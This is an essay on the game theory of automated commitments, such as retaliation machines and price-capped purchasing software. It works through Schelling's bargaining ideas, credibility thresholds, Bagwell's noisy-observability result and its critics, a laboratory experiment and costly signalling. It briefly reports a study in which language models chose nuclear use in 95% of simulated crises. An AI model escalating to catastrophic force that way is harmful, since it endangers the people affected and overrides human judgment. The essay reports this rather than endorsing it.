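# How declared automated AI commitments become believable to parties who cannot inspect them

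## What an automated commitment is and what a counterparty must believe about it

A declared automated commitment is a public or private statement that a machine will take a specified action when a specified condition occurs, without a further human decision. A government might announce that its missiles will launch automatically if an enemy destroys its capital. A company might tell suppliers that its purchasing software rejects every price above a fixed cap. The declarer wants to change the behaviour of another party, the counterparty, and hopes it will act as though the declarer could not later change its mind. The condition and the action form the trigger rule. An override is any way people can still stop or change the action after the declaration.

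The idea comes from bargaining theory, where giving up a choice can be an advantage. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and crash unless one swerves. Slantchev (2014) models a crisis between two states the same way in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. If both back down, each gets 0. If one stands firm and the other backs down, the firm side gets 1 and the other −1. If both stand firm, each gets −5. Collins points out in *Strategic moves and commitment* that chicken has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice. In both, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but nothing in the game settles which driver does which. Slantchev works out a third equilibrium, in which each side stands firm with a probability of one in five. Both then stand firm 4% of the time, and each side's average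 payoff is −0.2.

If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, the first driver can no longer swerve. The second must then choose between swerving, which gives −1, and crashing, which gives −5, so the second swerves. In Slantchev's version, a state burns the bridge behind its own army, and its expected result rises from −0.2 to 1.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the principle behind the steering wheel decades earlier, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He describes a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, and says the other driver yields on realising this. The other driver has to know about the commitment, so a driver who throws away the wheel unseen gives up the power to swerve and gains nothing. Two drivers who throw away their wheels at the same moment will crash, and Schelling's bargainers can get stuck in the same way when each signs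 a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, defines an agent's ability to commit as its ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own.

### Threats, promises and cheap talk

A threat is a pledge to penalize the counterparty if it does the wrong thing, and a promise is a pledge to benefit it if it does the right thing. Slantchev notes that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat does so only if it fails, because a successful threat never has to be carried out.

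Deterrent threats keep the counterparty from starting something, while compellent threats make it do something or stop. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for the second kind in *The Art of Commitment*. Someone who lays a minefield to deter intruders can leave it there and wait. Compellence needs a deadline, because the counterparty could otherwise put off complying forever, and it often requires the threatener to start the punishment and continue until the other side gives way. Machines are therefore better suited to deterrence. A trip-wire is already a simple automated commitment, and its position shows the intruder where the forbidden ground begins. A machine that compels would need a clock, a clear definition of compliance, and some way to assure the counterparty that a second demand will not follow the first.

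Announcing a threat or promise is easy. "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true," Schelling writes of American pledges to defend allies, and a true statement may still meet disbelief. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a statement that costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. A bare announcement about a machine is cheap talk. (A costly signal, by contrast, is more expensive for a bluffer than for an honest sender.)

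A declaration's credibility is also distinct from its effectiveness. Credibility is the probability that the counterparty gives to the declared action if the condition occurs, and effectiveness is whether the declaration changes what the counterparty does. A motorist may be certain of a parking fine and park anyway because the space is worth the money. A shopkeeper may think an arson threat is probably empty and still pay. Schelling links the two in *The Diplomacy of Violence* by explaining that coercion works when the target is better off complying, given the threatened penalty. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accordingly name credibility and effectiveness separately when they ask what strengthens a nuclear threat.

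### The case for giving a threat to a machine

The argument for automation begins with the problem that nobody has a reason to carry out a ruinous threat once it has failed to deter. Schelling's example is massive retaliation for a small encroachment. The threat is meant to prevent the encroachment, but after the encroachment has happened, retaliation can't prevent it and only invites the enemy's reply.

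A person who can still decide whether to act may therefore back down. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in a passage the Hudson Institute reprints, observed that for most people "revenge will have a lower priority than survival". The stigma against nuclear weapons adds political and social penalties for using them, as an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks points out. The counterparty can follow this reasoning, so it will expect the leader to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to offer what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

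A computer program has no survival of its own to weigh against revenge. War on the Rocks argues that the prospect of retaliation does not affect whether a program launches, unless its programmers write such considerations into it. Giving the decision to a program therefore removes the point at which a person would have backed down. A counterparty that understands this should expect the launch, and so should believe the threat even if it would not believe the same threat from a president.

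The argument about machines is sound for a fixed rule but weaker for a system that judges each crisis afresh. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Those models plainly did not shrink from escalation. But a threat needs a tight connection between the forbidden act and the punishment, and a model that fires in almost every crisis gives the counterparty little reason to behave well. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat, which favours a simple trip-wire over a system that judges each case.

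### Five things the counterparty must believe

Even for a fixed rule, the argument shows only that a machine of the described kind would act, not whether the description is true. The counterparty has heard a statement from a government or a firm, and a government with a motive to exaggerate its resolve has the same motive to exaggerate its machinery. Slantchev includes the missing condition in his account of automatic retaliation: the threatener must demonstrate that the system is in place and that the threatener is not free to change that.

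Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered no such demonstration when he spoke about Berlin with the American politician Averell Harriman. The conversation took place on 23 June 1959, according to an embassy despatch in the records of the U.S. Department of State. If the West sent in tanks, Khrushchev said, they would burn, and "our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling, who retells the scene from Harriman's article in *Life* magazine, adds that the colleagues around the table chorused the last word. He also remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles to launch at Washington at the time. The word "automatically" answered one doubt, whether a Soviet leader would risk Moscow over Berlin, and left a listener free to wonder whether there were rockets, or anything automatic about them. (The Soviet Union later built an automated retaliation system, Perimeter, and kept it secret.)

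A counterparty that takes such a declaration at face value accepts five separate claims. The table gives each claim an invented probability, only to show the arithmetic. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true, since, for example, a machine can't be switched on unless it exists.

| Claim | How it could be false | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine exists | The sender invented it, or never finished it | 0.8 | 0.80 |
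| It is switched on | The sender keeps it off except in a crisis, or always | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Its trigger rule is as stated | The real condition is narrower, or the real action milder | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Nobody will override it | Someone keeps a key, a code or a plug | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| It works | Sensors, communications or weapons fail | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Although each claim looks plausible on its own, the counterparty should think the machine will probably do nothing. The 0.36 figure is a lower bound on the chance of punishment, because a leader without a working machine might still retaliate by hand. But that remaining chance depends on human resolve, which the machine was meant to replace.

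A counterparty should be especially suspicious of the override, because it can let human reluctance back in. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment. In his example of a house purchase, the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. An automated commitment can similarly move the negotiation to whoever can shut the machine down.

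Prudent builders also have a good reason to keep an override. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to an innocent event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere, and Slantchev concludes that sound judgment will generally require human intervention. A counterparty that thinks the sender is prudent will therefore suspect that somebody can stop the machine, even if the sender declares otherwise.

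Trigger rules have a different weakness, which is that a rule may be exactly as stated and still not cover what the counterparty plans to do. Slantchev considers a rule against invasion and imagines the Soviet Union sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the local forces, then a division to keep order. No single step clearly counts as an invasion. When a rule is on the public record, several of the five doubts shrink. Slantchev gives the example of trade law, where many countries have standing procedures that impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports, and an exporter can look them up.

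### How much belief a threat needs

A credibility of 0.36 sounds like failure. Whether it is depends on the stakes. Suppose the counterparty gains *g* by crossing a line if nothing happens, and loses *D* if the machine acts. Holding back is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the machine acts, crossing is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pD*

and a counterparty that cares only about averages will yield once this falls below zero, that is, once

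*p* > *g*/(*g* + *D*).

For a military threat with *g* = 10 and *D* = 90, the threshold is 0.1. At a credibility of 0.36, crossing the line has an expected value of 6.4 − 32.4 = −26, so the counterparty doesn't cross, even though it thinks the machine will probably do nothing. The five probabilities could fall to about 0.63 each before the threat stopped working.

A larger punishment can offset more doubt. If *D* rises to 990, the threshold drops to 0.01. Schelling accepted this with a limit, which is that a threat is too large if its size interferes with its credibility. Automation removes one way that happens, since a program can inflict a large punishment as easily as a small one, but others remain. A sensible owner would hesitate to build a machine that could destroy them through a false alarm, or would build it and leave it switched off, so a larger *D* can lower the probabilities at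 the top of the table.

In commerce the penalties are usually milder, so by the same formula a counterparty must be far more confident that a commitment is real before yielding to it. Schelling describes a house worth $20,000 to a buyer whose board of directors has authorized its agent to pay at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows all this and has made no commitment of its own, the agent gets the house for $16,000. Suppose a purchasing program with a fixed budget replaces the agent, and the seller, who could get $15,000 elsewhere, considers holding out for $19,000. If the cap is a bluff, holding out gains the seller $3,000 over selling at $16,000. If the cap is real and the deal collapses, the seller loses $1,000. The threshold is therefore 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. A seller who thinks there is a 0.36 probability that the cap is real will hold out, for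 an expected gain of $1,560.

The program's position is worse still if the seller can ask for $19,000, be refused, and then return to $16,000. The seller then risks almost nothing by testing the cap, and has no reason to give way without testing it unless practically certain that the cap is real. A buyer in that market needs either a cap that the seller can check or a refusal that ends the deal, which is part of the appeal of enforceable contracts for software agents.

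### How much belief a promise needs

With a promise, the loss comes when the machine fails to do what its owner said. Suppose a state declares that its launch software will block any first strike, and a rival is deciding whether to take its own forces off alert. Relying on the promise gains *G* if the promise holds and loses *L* if it does not. If *q* is the probability that it holds, relying on it is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is above zero only when

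*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

For *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 0.9. At a credibility of 0.36, relying on the commitment is worth 3.6 − 57.6 = −54, so the rival keeps its forces on alert. For credibility to exceed 0.9, the five probabilities would have to average about 0.98.

A counterparty facing the threat suffers a catastrophe if the declaration is true, while one relying on the promise suffers a catastrophe if it is false. Even a modest chance of catastrophe is frightening, so the same doubt can leave the threat effective and undermine the promise. With these stakes, any credibility between 0.1 and 0.9 is enough to deter but too little to reassure. This asymmetry comes from the sizes of the gains and losses, so not every threat or promise follows this pattern. The purchasing cap is a threat that needs high credibility to deter, and a promise that risks 1 to gain 10 needs a credibility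 of only about 0.09.

Promises of restraint between states usually have the unfavourable stakes. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that enemies may go to war even when some agreement would leave both better off, because neither can bind itself to keep it. A machine that could bind them would be valuable, but it would have to meet the higher of the two thresholds. Existing pledges about nuclear weapons and AI are far from meeting it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* finds no agreed definitions and no accountability mechanisms for the principle that humans should keep control over nuclear use.

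Schelling suggests lowering the threshold by dividing the promise into instalments. Two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be afraid to go first. If they alternate small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time. In the numbers above, suppose that the rival stands down in ten equal steps and that a false promise is exposed at the first. The possible loss falls from 90 to 9, the gain from a promise kept to the end is still 10, and the threshold drops from 0.9 to 9/19, or about 0.47. This does not help against a cheat who behaves well until the last and largest opportunity.

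A threat also depends on a believable promise to spare the counterparty if it complies. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who expects not to be shot for standing still. Suppose the counterparty thinks the machine will act with probability *r* even if nobody crosses the line, through a false alarm or because its real rule is harsher than the stated one, and that the loss would again be *D*. Holding back is now worth −*rD* instead of 0, and the threat works only if *p* exceeds (*g* + *rD*)/(*g* + *D*). With the military figures, an *r* of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.19. An *r* of 0.3 raises it to 0.37, so the machine with a credibility of 0.36 no longer deters.

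## Whether a commitment has any value when it cannot be seen clearly

These thresholds take the counterparty's beliefs as given, but a real counterparty has to form them, partly from evidence about the machine and partly by asking whether the sender would want to run one. If that second kind of reasoning convinces the counterparty that it already knows the answer, it will ignore the evidence. The sender's conduct then makes no difference to the counterparty, so the sender has no reason to bear the cost of a real machine.

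Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) kept the first assumption but relaxed the second, and showed formally that "even a slight amount of noise" in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

### Bagwell's example

The example has a leader, who moves first, and a follower. Each chooses S or C, named after Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who studied how rival firms choose how much to produce. The same payoffs can describe an automated threat if S means running the machine and C means leaving it off for the leader, while S means yielding and C means resisting for the follower. The leader's payoff is listed first.

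| | Counterparty yields (S) | Counterparty resists (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader runs the machine (S) | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader leaves it off (C) | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Running the machine lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the counterparty does. This loss could represent the danger of a false alarm. The leader gains 2 if the counterparty yields. The counterparty prefers to yield if the machine is running and to resist if it is not.

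If the counterparty cannot see whether the machine is on, the leader leaves it off, the counterparty resists, and each gets a payoff of 4. If the counterparty can see this perfectly, it yields when the machine is on and resists when it is off. The leader then runs the machine, because doing so gives it 5 instead of 4.

Now suppose the counterparty relies on an intelligence report that is wrong with probability *e*, say one time in a hundred. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always runs the machine. In an equilibrium each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy, so the counterparty would expect the machine to be on, treat any report that it is off as an error, and yield whatever the report says. The leader could then switch the machine off and collect 6 instead of 5.

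If the counterparty expects the machine to be off, it dismisses any report that the machine is running and always resists. The leader then gets 4 by leaving the machine off and 3 by running it, so it leaves the machine off. This is the only pure equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises), and it gives the leader the same payoff it would get if the counterparty could not observe the machine at all.

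Intelligence about a secret weapon fits this pattern well, because almost any report could arise whether or not the machine is operating. An analyst who is convinced that the machine exists will interpret a quiet site as concealment, while one who is convinced that no sane government would run it will interpret a new antenna as a decoy.

The result seems perverse, and Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, objects to the step in which the follower dismisses a contrary report as an error. Kim imagines a worker whose output matches the worker's effort 9,999 times in 10,000. Under the standard rule, an employer who expected hard work and sees poor output must blame the rare mismatch. Kim finds it more reasonable to suspect the worker, and proposes a looser rule that lets the follower drop its expectation when the evidence would have been very unlikely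 under it. This rule brings back the outcome in which the leader commits, but the no-commitment outcome also remains possible, so a leader still can't count on being believed.

### A leader who might not go through with it

Bagwell's argument depends on the counterparty being certain, before the report arrives, whether the machine is on. Suppose instead that it gives probability *x* to the machine being on. If the report is "off", either the machine is on and the report is wrong, which has probability *xe*, or the machine is off and the report is right, which has probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *e*). With these payoffs, the counterparty resists if the second probability is larger, which happens when *x* is below 1 − *e*. Similarly, it yields after a report of "on" if *x* is above *e*. At an error rate of 0.1, it therefore follows the report as long as *x* is between 0.1 and 0.9.

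In a pure equilibrium the prior belief is 0 or 1, which is outside that range. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied to Bagwell that the leader need not be so predictable. If players may randomise and the noise is small, the game also has an equilibrium close to the original outcome.

With *e* = 0.1, the leader in this equilibrium runs the machine with probability 0.9, at the edge of the range. After a report of "on", the machine is almost certainly running (0.81 against 0.01), and the counterparty yields. After a report of "off", the machine is equally likely to be running or off (0.9 × 0.1 against 0.1 × 0.9). Yielding and resisting are then each worth 2.5 on average, so the counterparty is willing to randomise between them, yielding with probability *y*.

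The leader must also be willing to randomise. If it runs the machine, the counterparty yields with probability 0.9 + 0.1*y*, and the leader expects

3 + 2(0.9 + 0.1*y*) = 4.8 + 0.2*y*.

If it leaves the machine off, the counterparty yields with probability 0.1 + 0.9*y*, and the leader expects

4 + 2(0.1 + 0.9*y*) = 4.2 + 1.8*y*.

The leader's two expected payoffs both equal 4.875 when *y* = 0.375. The leader keeps seven-eighths of the advantage it would lose under Bagwell's result, because it leaves the machine off just often enough for the counterparty to take reports seriously.

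The same steps work for other error rates:

| Chance that a report is wrong | Leader runs the machine | Counterparty yields after "off" | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 4.875 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 4.67 |
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 4.54 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used a computer to find every equilibrium of this game and found that the high-commitment one requires a signal that is right at least three times in four. If the counterparty acts on the signal, running the machine raises the chance that the counterparty yields from *e*, the signal's error rate, to 1 − *e*. This adds 2(1 − 2*e*) to the leader's payoff, but running the machine subtracts 1, so the leader is worse off running it once *e* exceeds 0.25. If running it subtracted only 0.2, the error rate could be as high as 0.45.

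Turocy's calculation also gives a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely runs the machine. At an error rate of 0.1, the leader runs it one time in ten and averages 4.125. The theory therefore allows three outcomes, worth 4, 4.125 and 4.875 to the leader, but does not determine which will occur. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how rational players settle on an equilibrium, and their method selects the high-commitment equilibrium.

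Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, reached a less encouraging answer by asking where populations of players would end up through learning, imitation or evolution. Almost every process they studied could lead to the no-commitment outcome, and several led only there. In one family of processes with occasional random mistakes, it is the only long-run result whenever the population is larger than 1/*e*, where *e* is the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1, that means more than ten players. The exception was a process in which players constantly adjust to the exact mix of strategies on the other side, and Oechssler and Schlag consider it somewhat unrealistic for players to know that much. Two governments facing each other over one machine have no population to learn from, so they can't use either approach to predict what will happen.

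Other work finds that the mixed equilibrium survives in some settings but not in others. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that with many players and typical payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation survives small noise. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) finds that the mixed equilibrium no longer preserves the commitment's value when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. This is probably because the leader has to be exactly indifferent, and the supplier could get it to buy by lowering the price slightly. A government that buys its machine from a contractor is in the same position as the leader.

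### Where real doubt comes from

A counterparty could doubt whether a government has switched on a retaliation system because it does not know what the government wants. This is a more natural source of doubt than a lottery, since a government is unlikely to make that decision at random. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studies a leader who knows something about its own payoffs that the follower does not. If the follower's observation of the leader's move is only slightly noisy, every equilibrium is close to the full-commitment outcome, except that leaders with payoffs in some range may all act alike.

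A simplified version shows why. Suppose the counterparty thinks that 20% of governments would run the machine anyway, because they distrust their own officers, and 20% would never run it, because they fear accidents. The other 60% have the payoffs in Bagwell's example. Whatever this middle group does, the counterparty's prior probability that the machine is running lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With an error rate of 0.1, that is well within the range where the counterparty acts on its reports. A government in the middle group therefore gets 4.8 from running the machine and 4.2 from leaving it off. It runs the machine without needing to randomise, so the no-commitment outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

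Kim notes that the advantage of moving first may not return if the leader's secret matters to the follower in its own right. For example, a government that runs a doomsday machine because it is reckless may also be more likely to start a war. A rival that detects the machine would then learn about both the machine and the greater risk of war.

Mistakes in carrying out a decision can have the same effect as private information. Oechssler and Schlag mention a 1996 result by Adolph that commitment regains its value if leaders sometimes fail to do what they chose. If engineers fail to get the machine running 15% of the time, the counterparty's prior belief that it is running can't exceed 0.85. If reports are wrong 10% of the time, the counterparty then takes a report of "off" seriously.

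Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, cover these cases with one principle. When followers are free to ignore what they see, or not to look, the leader's commitment has value only if information is worth something to them. The value of information is the difference in payoff between a follower who sees the leader's move and an otherwise identical follower who does not, when the leader doesn't know which of them it faces. It is zero in a pure equilibrium with no private information, because both followers already know what the leader did. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that information nearly always has some value, since nobody is absolutely certain how another person will behave without watching.

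That is persuasive for clear observations but proves less for noisy ones. If reports have an error rate of 0.1, a counterparty that is 95% sure the machine is on will still yield after a report of "off". A report can change the counterparty's mind only if its doubt is larger than the error rate, so less doubt is needed when reports are more accurate.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a different kind of imperfection, in which the follower sees either the truth or nothing. Their leader gets 7 by committing successfully and 6 without commitment. It always commits if the follower sees the truth at least three-quarters of the time, and never commits if the follower sees it less than two-thirds of the time. Between those thresholds the leader randomises, and the informed follower earns an average of 3.33, compared with 2.67 for the uninformed one.

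In the machine game, suppose the counterparty sees the truth with probability *p*. Running the machine gains the leader 1 when the counterparty sees the truth (5 instead of 4) and loses the leader 1 when it doesn't. The leader therefore does better by running it whenever *p* is above one-half, whatever an uninformed counterparty does. So proof that arrives 60% of the time supports a firm commitment, while a report that always arrives and is right 99% of the time may not, because the counterparty has to respond to proof but can explain away a report that might be wrong.

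The counterparty may prefer not to receive the proof. In the machine game, it gets a payoff of 4 if everyone knows that it cannot see the commitment and 2 if everyone knows that it can. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that the follower, here the counterparty, is hurt by the leader's knowing that it is informed, rather than by the information itself. A rival might therefore sensibly decline an invitation to tour a retaliation system.

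### Paying to look

Observing a commitment also costs money, and even a small cost can undermine the commitment's value. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader produces the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. A follower who has worked out what the leader will do won't pay to confirm it. The leader knows this and acts as if unobserved.

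When the only choice is between on and off, randomising can again preserve the commitment's value. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit this finding to a 2004 paper by Várdy. Suppose that looking always reveals the truth but lowers the counterparty's payoff by 0.05. In one equilibrium, the leader runs the machine with probability 0.95, and the counterparty looks half the time and yields when it doesn't look. Looking has a 5% chance of finding the machine off, in which case the counterparty gains 1 by resisting, so the expected gain from looking is also 0.05. The leader gets 5 by running the machine. Leaving it off gives the leader 4 if the counterparty looks and 6 if not, which also averages 5, so the commitment keeps its full value.

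This escape is unavailable when the leader chooses an amount. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) considers two lobbyists competing for a favourable law, where the second can pay to learn how much effort the first has made. Whatever the chance of being watched, the first lobbyist's expected payoff rises with effort to a single peak and then falls, so one level of effort is best and randomising would lower the payoff. The second lobbyist can calculate that level and so has no reason to pay to look. The number of missiles behind an automated threat and the sensitivity of its sensors are such amounts, but whether the system is switched on is a yes-or-no choice.

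Commitment still has value in a tournament, where the second player can pay to see the first player's result instead of their effort. In a long jump, for example, the second jumper sees how far the first one jumped. Luck affects the distance, so seeing it is useful even to someone who can predict the first jumper's effort exactly. If the price of looking is low enough, the commitment keeps all its value. Watching a rival's test launch is similar, but a successful test shows that a missile works without showing whether anyone has connected it to an automatic trigger.

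*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational, for instance when they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. A leader who plays this way is never entirely predictable, so checking the leader's move can be worth the price.

### How people played the game

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their payoffs, in German marks, were 4.80 and 2.40 for SS, 1.60 and 0.80 for SC, 6.40 and 3.20 for CS, and 3.20 and 4.80 for CC. This game is strategically the same as the one above and has the same equilibrium probabilities.

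The experiment had 120 economics undergraduates, with 40 assigned to each of three versions with signal error rates of zero, 1% and 10%. Half were leaders and half followers, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker and hid it in an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal on the outside would be true. The follower read the signal and wrote down a reply before opening the envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise. The table gives the number of leaders who chose S.

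| Error rate | Leaders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 | n/a |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 | n/a |
| 10% | 20 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 | n/a |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, every leader chooses C. Play roughly resembled this in the first round with 10% noise, when about two-thirds of leaders chose C in one session and eight of eleven did in the other, but fewer chose C as they gained experience. With 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders were committing by the fifth round, more than with no noise at all. Huck and Müller suspect that, in the game without noise, students who understood it had grown bored and begun to experiment.

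The followers caused the change by treating the signal as fact, which leaders learned to take advantage of. Bagwell's equilibrium requires followers to ignore a signal of S and play C, but they did so in only 16 of 212 cases. The leaders' last-round choices are statistically compatible with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, but 11 leaders are too few to test it closely, and hardly any followers received a signal of C. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four variants of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's equilibrium among experienced players.

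Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a similar result from a 2004 experiment by Morgan and Várdy, in which followers had to pay to see the leader's move. Leaders kept their advantage when the price was low and lost it when the price was high.

The experiment's results are more encouraging for pricing software than for doomsday machines. The students knew the exact error rate, and they learned after each round whether the signal had been true. A firm whose purchasing program deals with hundreds of suppliers might learn in a similar way. Two nuclear powers in a crisis are closer to the position of the students in the first round, when noise did the most harm.

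### Secret instructions

A counterparty may know that an agent is in charge without knowing what the agent has to do. Economists have long argued that an owner can gain by handing decisions to a manager with different incentives, but Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer include this among the commitments that depend on rivals observing the earlier choice. Replacing the manager with a program does not solve this problem if the program is secret.

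Suppose the counterparty in the machine game can see the silo and the computer, but the owner can secretly load either a program that launches or one that does not. The owner prefers the harmless program whether or not the counterparty yields. The counterparty can work this out, so it resists, and the owner gets a payoff of 4. The visible hardware does not make the owner's threat more credible, because either program could run on it.

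A secret instruction is more likely to work if the owner loses nothing by keeping it. Suppose again that a purchasing program has a $16,000 cap and its owner values the house at $20,000. If the seller believes in the cap and asks for $16,000, the program pays $16,000 whether its cap is really $16,000 or secretly $20,000. The owner therefore gains nothing by cheating, and the seller's belief can be correct.

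This arrangement breaks down if there is even a small chance that the seller will ignore the cap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the seller asks for $19,000 anyway, out of stubbornness or by mistake. In that case, a buyer with the real cap misses a purchase that would have gained it $1,000, which is an average loss of $10. The secret higher cap avoids this loss, so the owner should install it, and a seller who follows this reasoning should ask for more. A retaliation machine's commitment is even weaker, because its owner bears the risk of a false alarm even while the threat is working. Programs that can read each other's code don't have this problem, because their instructions aren't secret.

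### Which assumptions fit a declared machine

Bagwell's result applies only if the leader would rather not run the machine, ignoring its influence on the counterparty. This is plausible for a system that might start a nuclear war by accident, but much less so for purchasing software that also saves on wages. If running the machine raised the leader's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, the leader would run it whatever anyone believed, and the counterparty could safely predict that it was on without observing it.

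The model understates the problem of overrides, because its leader makes one final choice before the follower acts. If the system can be overridden later, even a perfectly accurate report that it was live at noon gives a rival little evidence that it will still be live at midnight.

The model also optimistically treats noise as honest error at a rate both sides know, whereas real governments hide machines and stage displays. Suppose a leader with a dead machine can produce an "on" report with probability *f*, while a live machine is misreported 10% of the time. Running the machine then raises the chance of an "on" report from *f* to 0.9. This covers its cost only if 2(0.9 − *f*) is at least 1, so *f* can be no higher than 0.4. A government known to be good at faking therefore has less reason to build a real machine. A public declaration doesn't fix this, because it is cheap talk.

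The model is too pessimistic in other respects. A rival rarely knows the leader's fears and preferences exactly, so the uncertainty that Maggi's argument requires is usually present. Some evidence, such as a thorough inspection, could also rule out a dead machine altogether, and Bagwell's result does not cover such evidence.

A commitment is also easier to see when it is acted on repeatedly. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) explains that researchers who model security patrols usually assume the defender can commit, because an attacker can watch many patrols and learn their pattern before striking. Suppliers can likewise learn how a purchasing program behaves by dealing with it many times. But a retaliation machine that deters successfully never launches, so its rival has no past launches to learn the trigger rule from.

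## Costly signals and what building a machine proves

If a retaliation machine has never fired, its owner can offer its expense as evidence that the threat is real. A government that has spent billions on sensors and launch links seems unlikely to be bluffing, though that depends on how much a bluffer would have been willing to spend.

### When a cost separates honest senders from bluffers

A costly signal is less worthwhile for a bluffer than for an honest sender. Suppose two governments each announce a machine that will retaliate if a rival seizes a disputed province. The honest government has such a machine and will let it fire, while the bluffer has none and will do nothing. If the rival disbelieves them and takes the province, each government loses 4, and the honest one loses another 6 in the war that follows. Being believed is therefore worth 10 to the honest government and 4 to the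 bluffer.

Now suppose each government can pay a cost *c*, which it never recovers, and the rival believes only a government that pays. Paying leaves the honest government with 10 − *c* and the bluffer with 4 − *c*, while refusing leaves each with 0. The honest government pays if *c* is below 10, and the bluffer refuses if *c* is above 4. So when

4 < *c* < 10,

only the honest government pays, and the rival is right to believe it. This is a separating outcome.

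At a cost of 3, both would pay to be believed by the rival. The rival would see the same behaviour from each and learn nothing, which is called a pooling outcome. Above 10, neither pays, so the honest government cannot prove its honesty. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a similar problem for AI companies, since even well-intentioned ones may be unable to afford better practices.

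A cost below 4 can still carry some information if only some bluffers pay it. Suppose 30% of governments are honest, and the rival holds back only if it thinks retaliation is at least 50% likely. If everyone paid 3, the rival's estimate would stay at 30% and it would take the province, so nobody would pay. In one equilibrium, all the honest governments and three-sevenths of the bluffers pay. Half of those who pay are then honest, so seeing a government pay raises the rival's estimate from 30% to 50%. At 50% the rival is indifferent between holding back and taking the province, and it holds back three times in four. This gives a bluffer an expected benefit of 3, just enough to cover the cost.

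A signal can be credible without costing an honest sender anything. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender. A cost of 5 that fell only on bluffers would distinguish the two governments just as well, and the honest one would keep its full 10.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. The leader can sink costs by paying at the outset, for instance to mobilize troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty, such as voters' anger, that applies only if the leader fails to follow through.

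Suppose the rival tests one declaration in ten by seizing the province anyway. A bluffer facing a penalty *T* for doing nothing gains 4 nine times in ten and pays *T* once, so its expected gain is

0.9 × 4 − 0.1*T* = 3.6 − 0.1*T*.

If the bluffer always backed down, the penalty would have to exceed 36 to make bluffing unprofitable. But fighting is only 6 worse than giving up the province. Once the penalty exceeds 6, a government without a machine would rather retaliate by hand than do nothing, so its threat is no longer a bluff.

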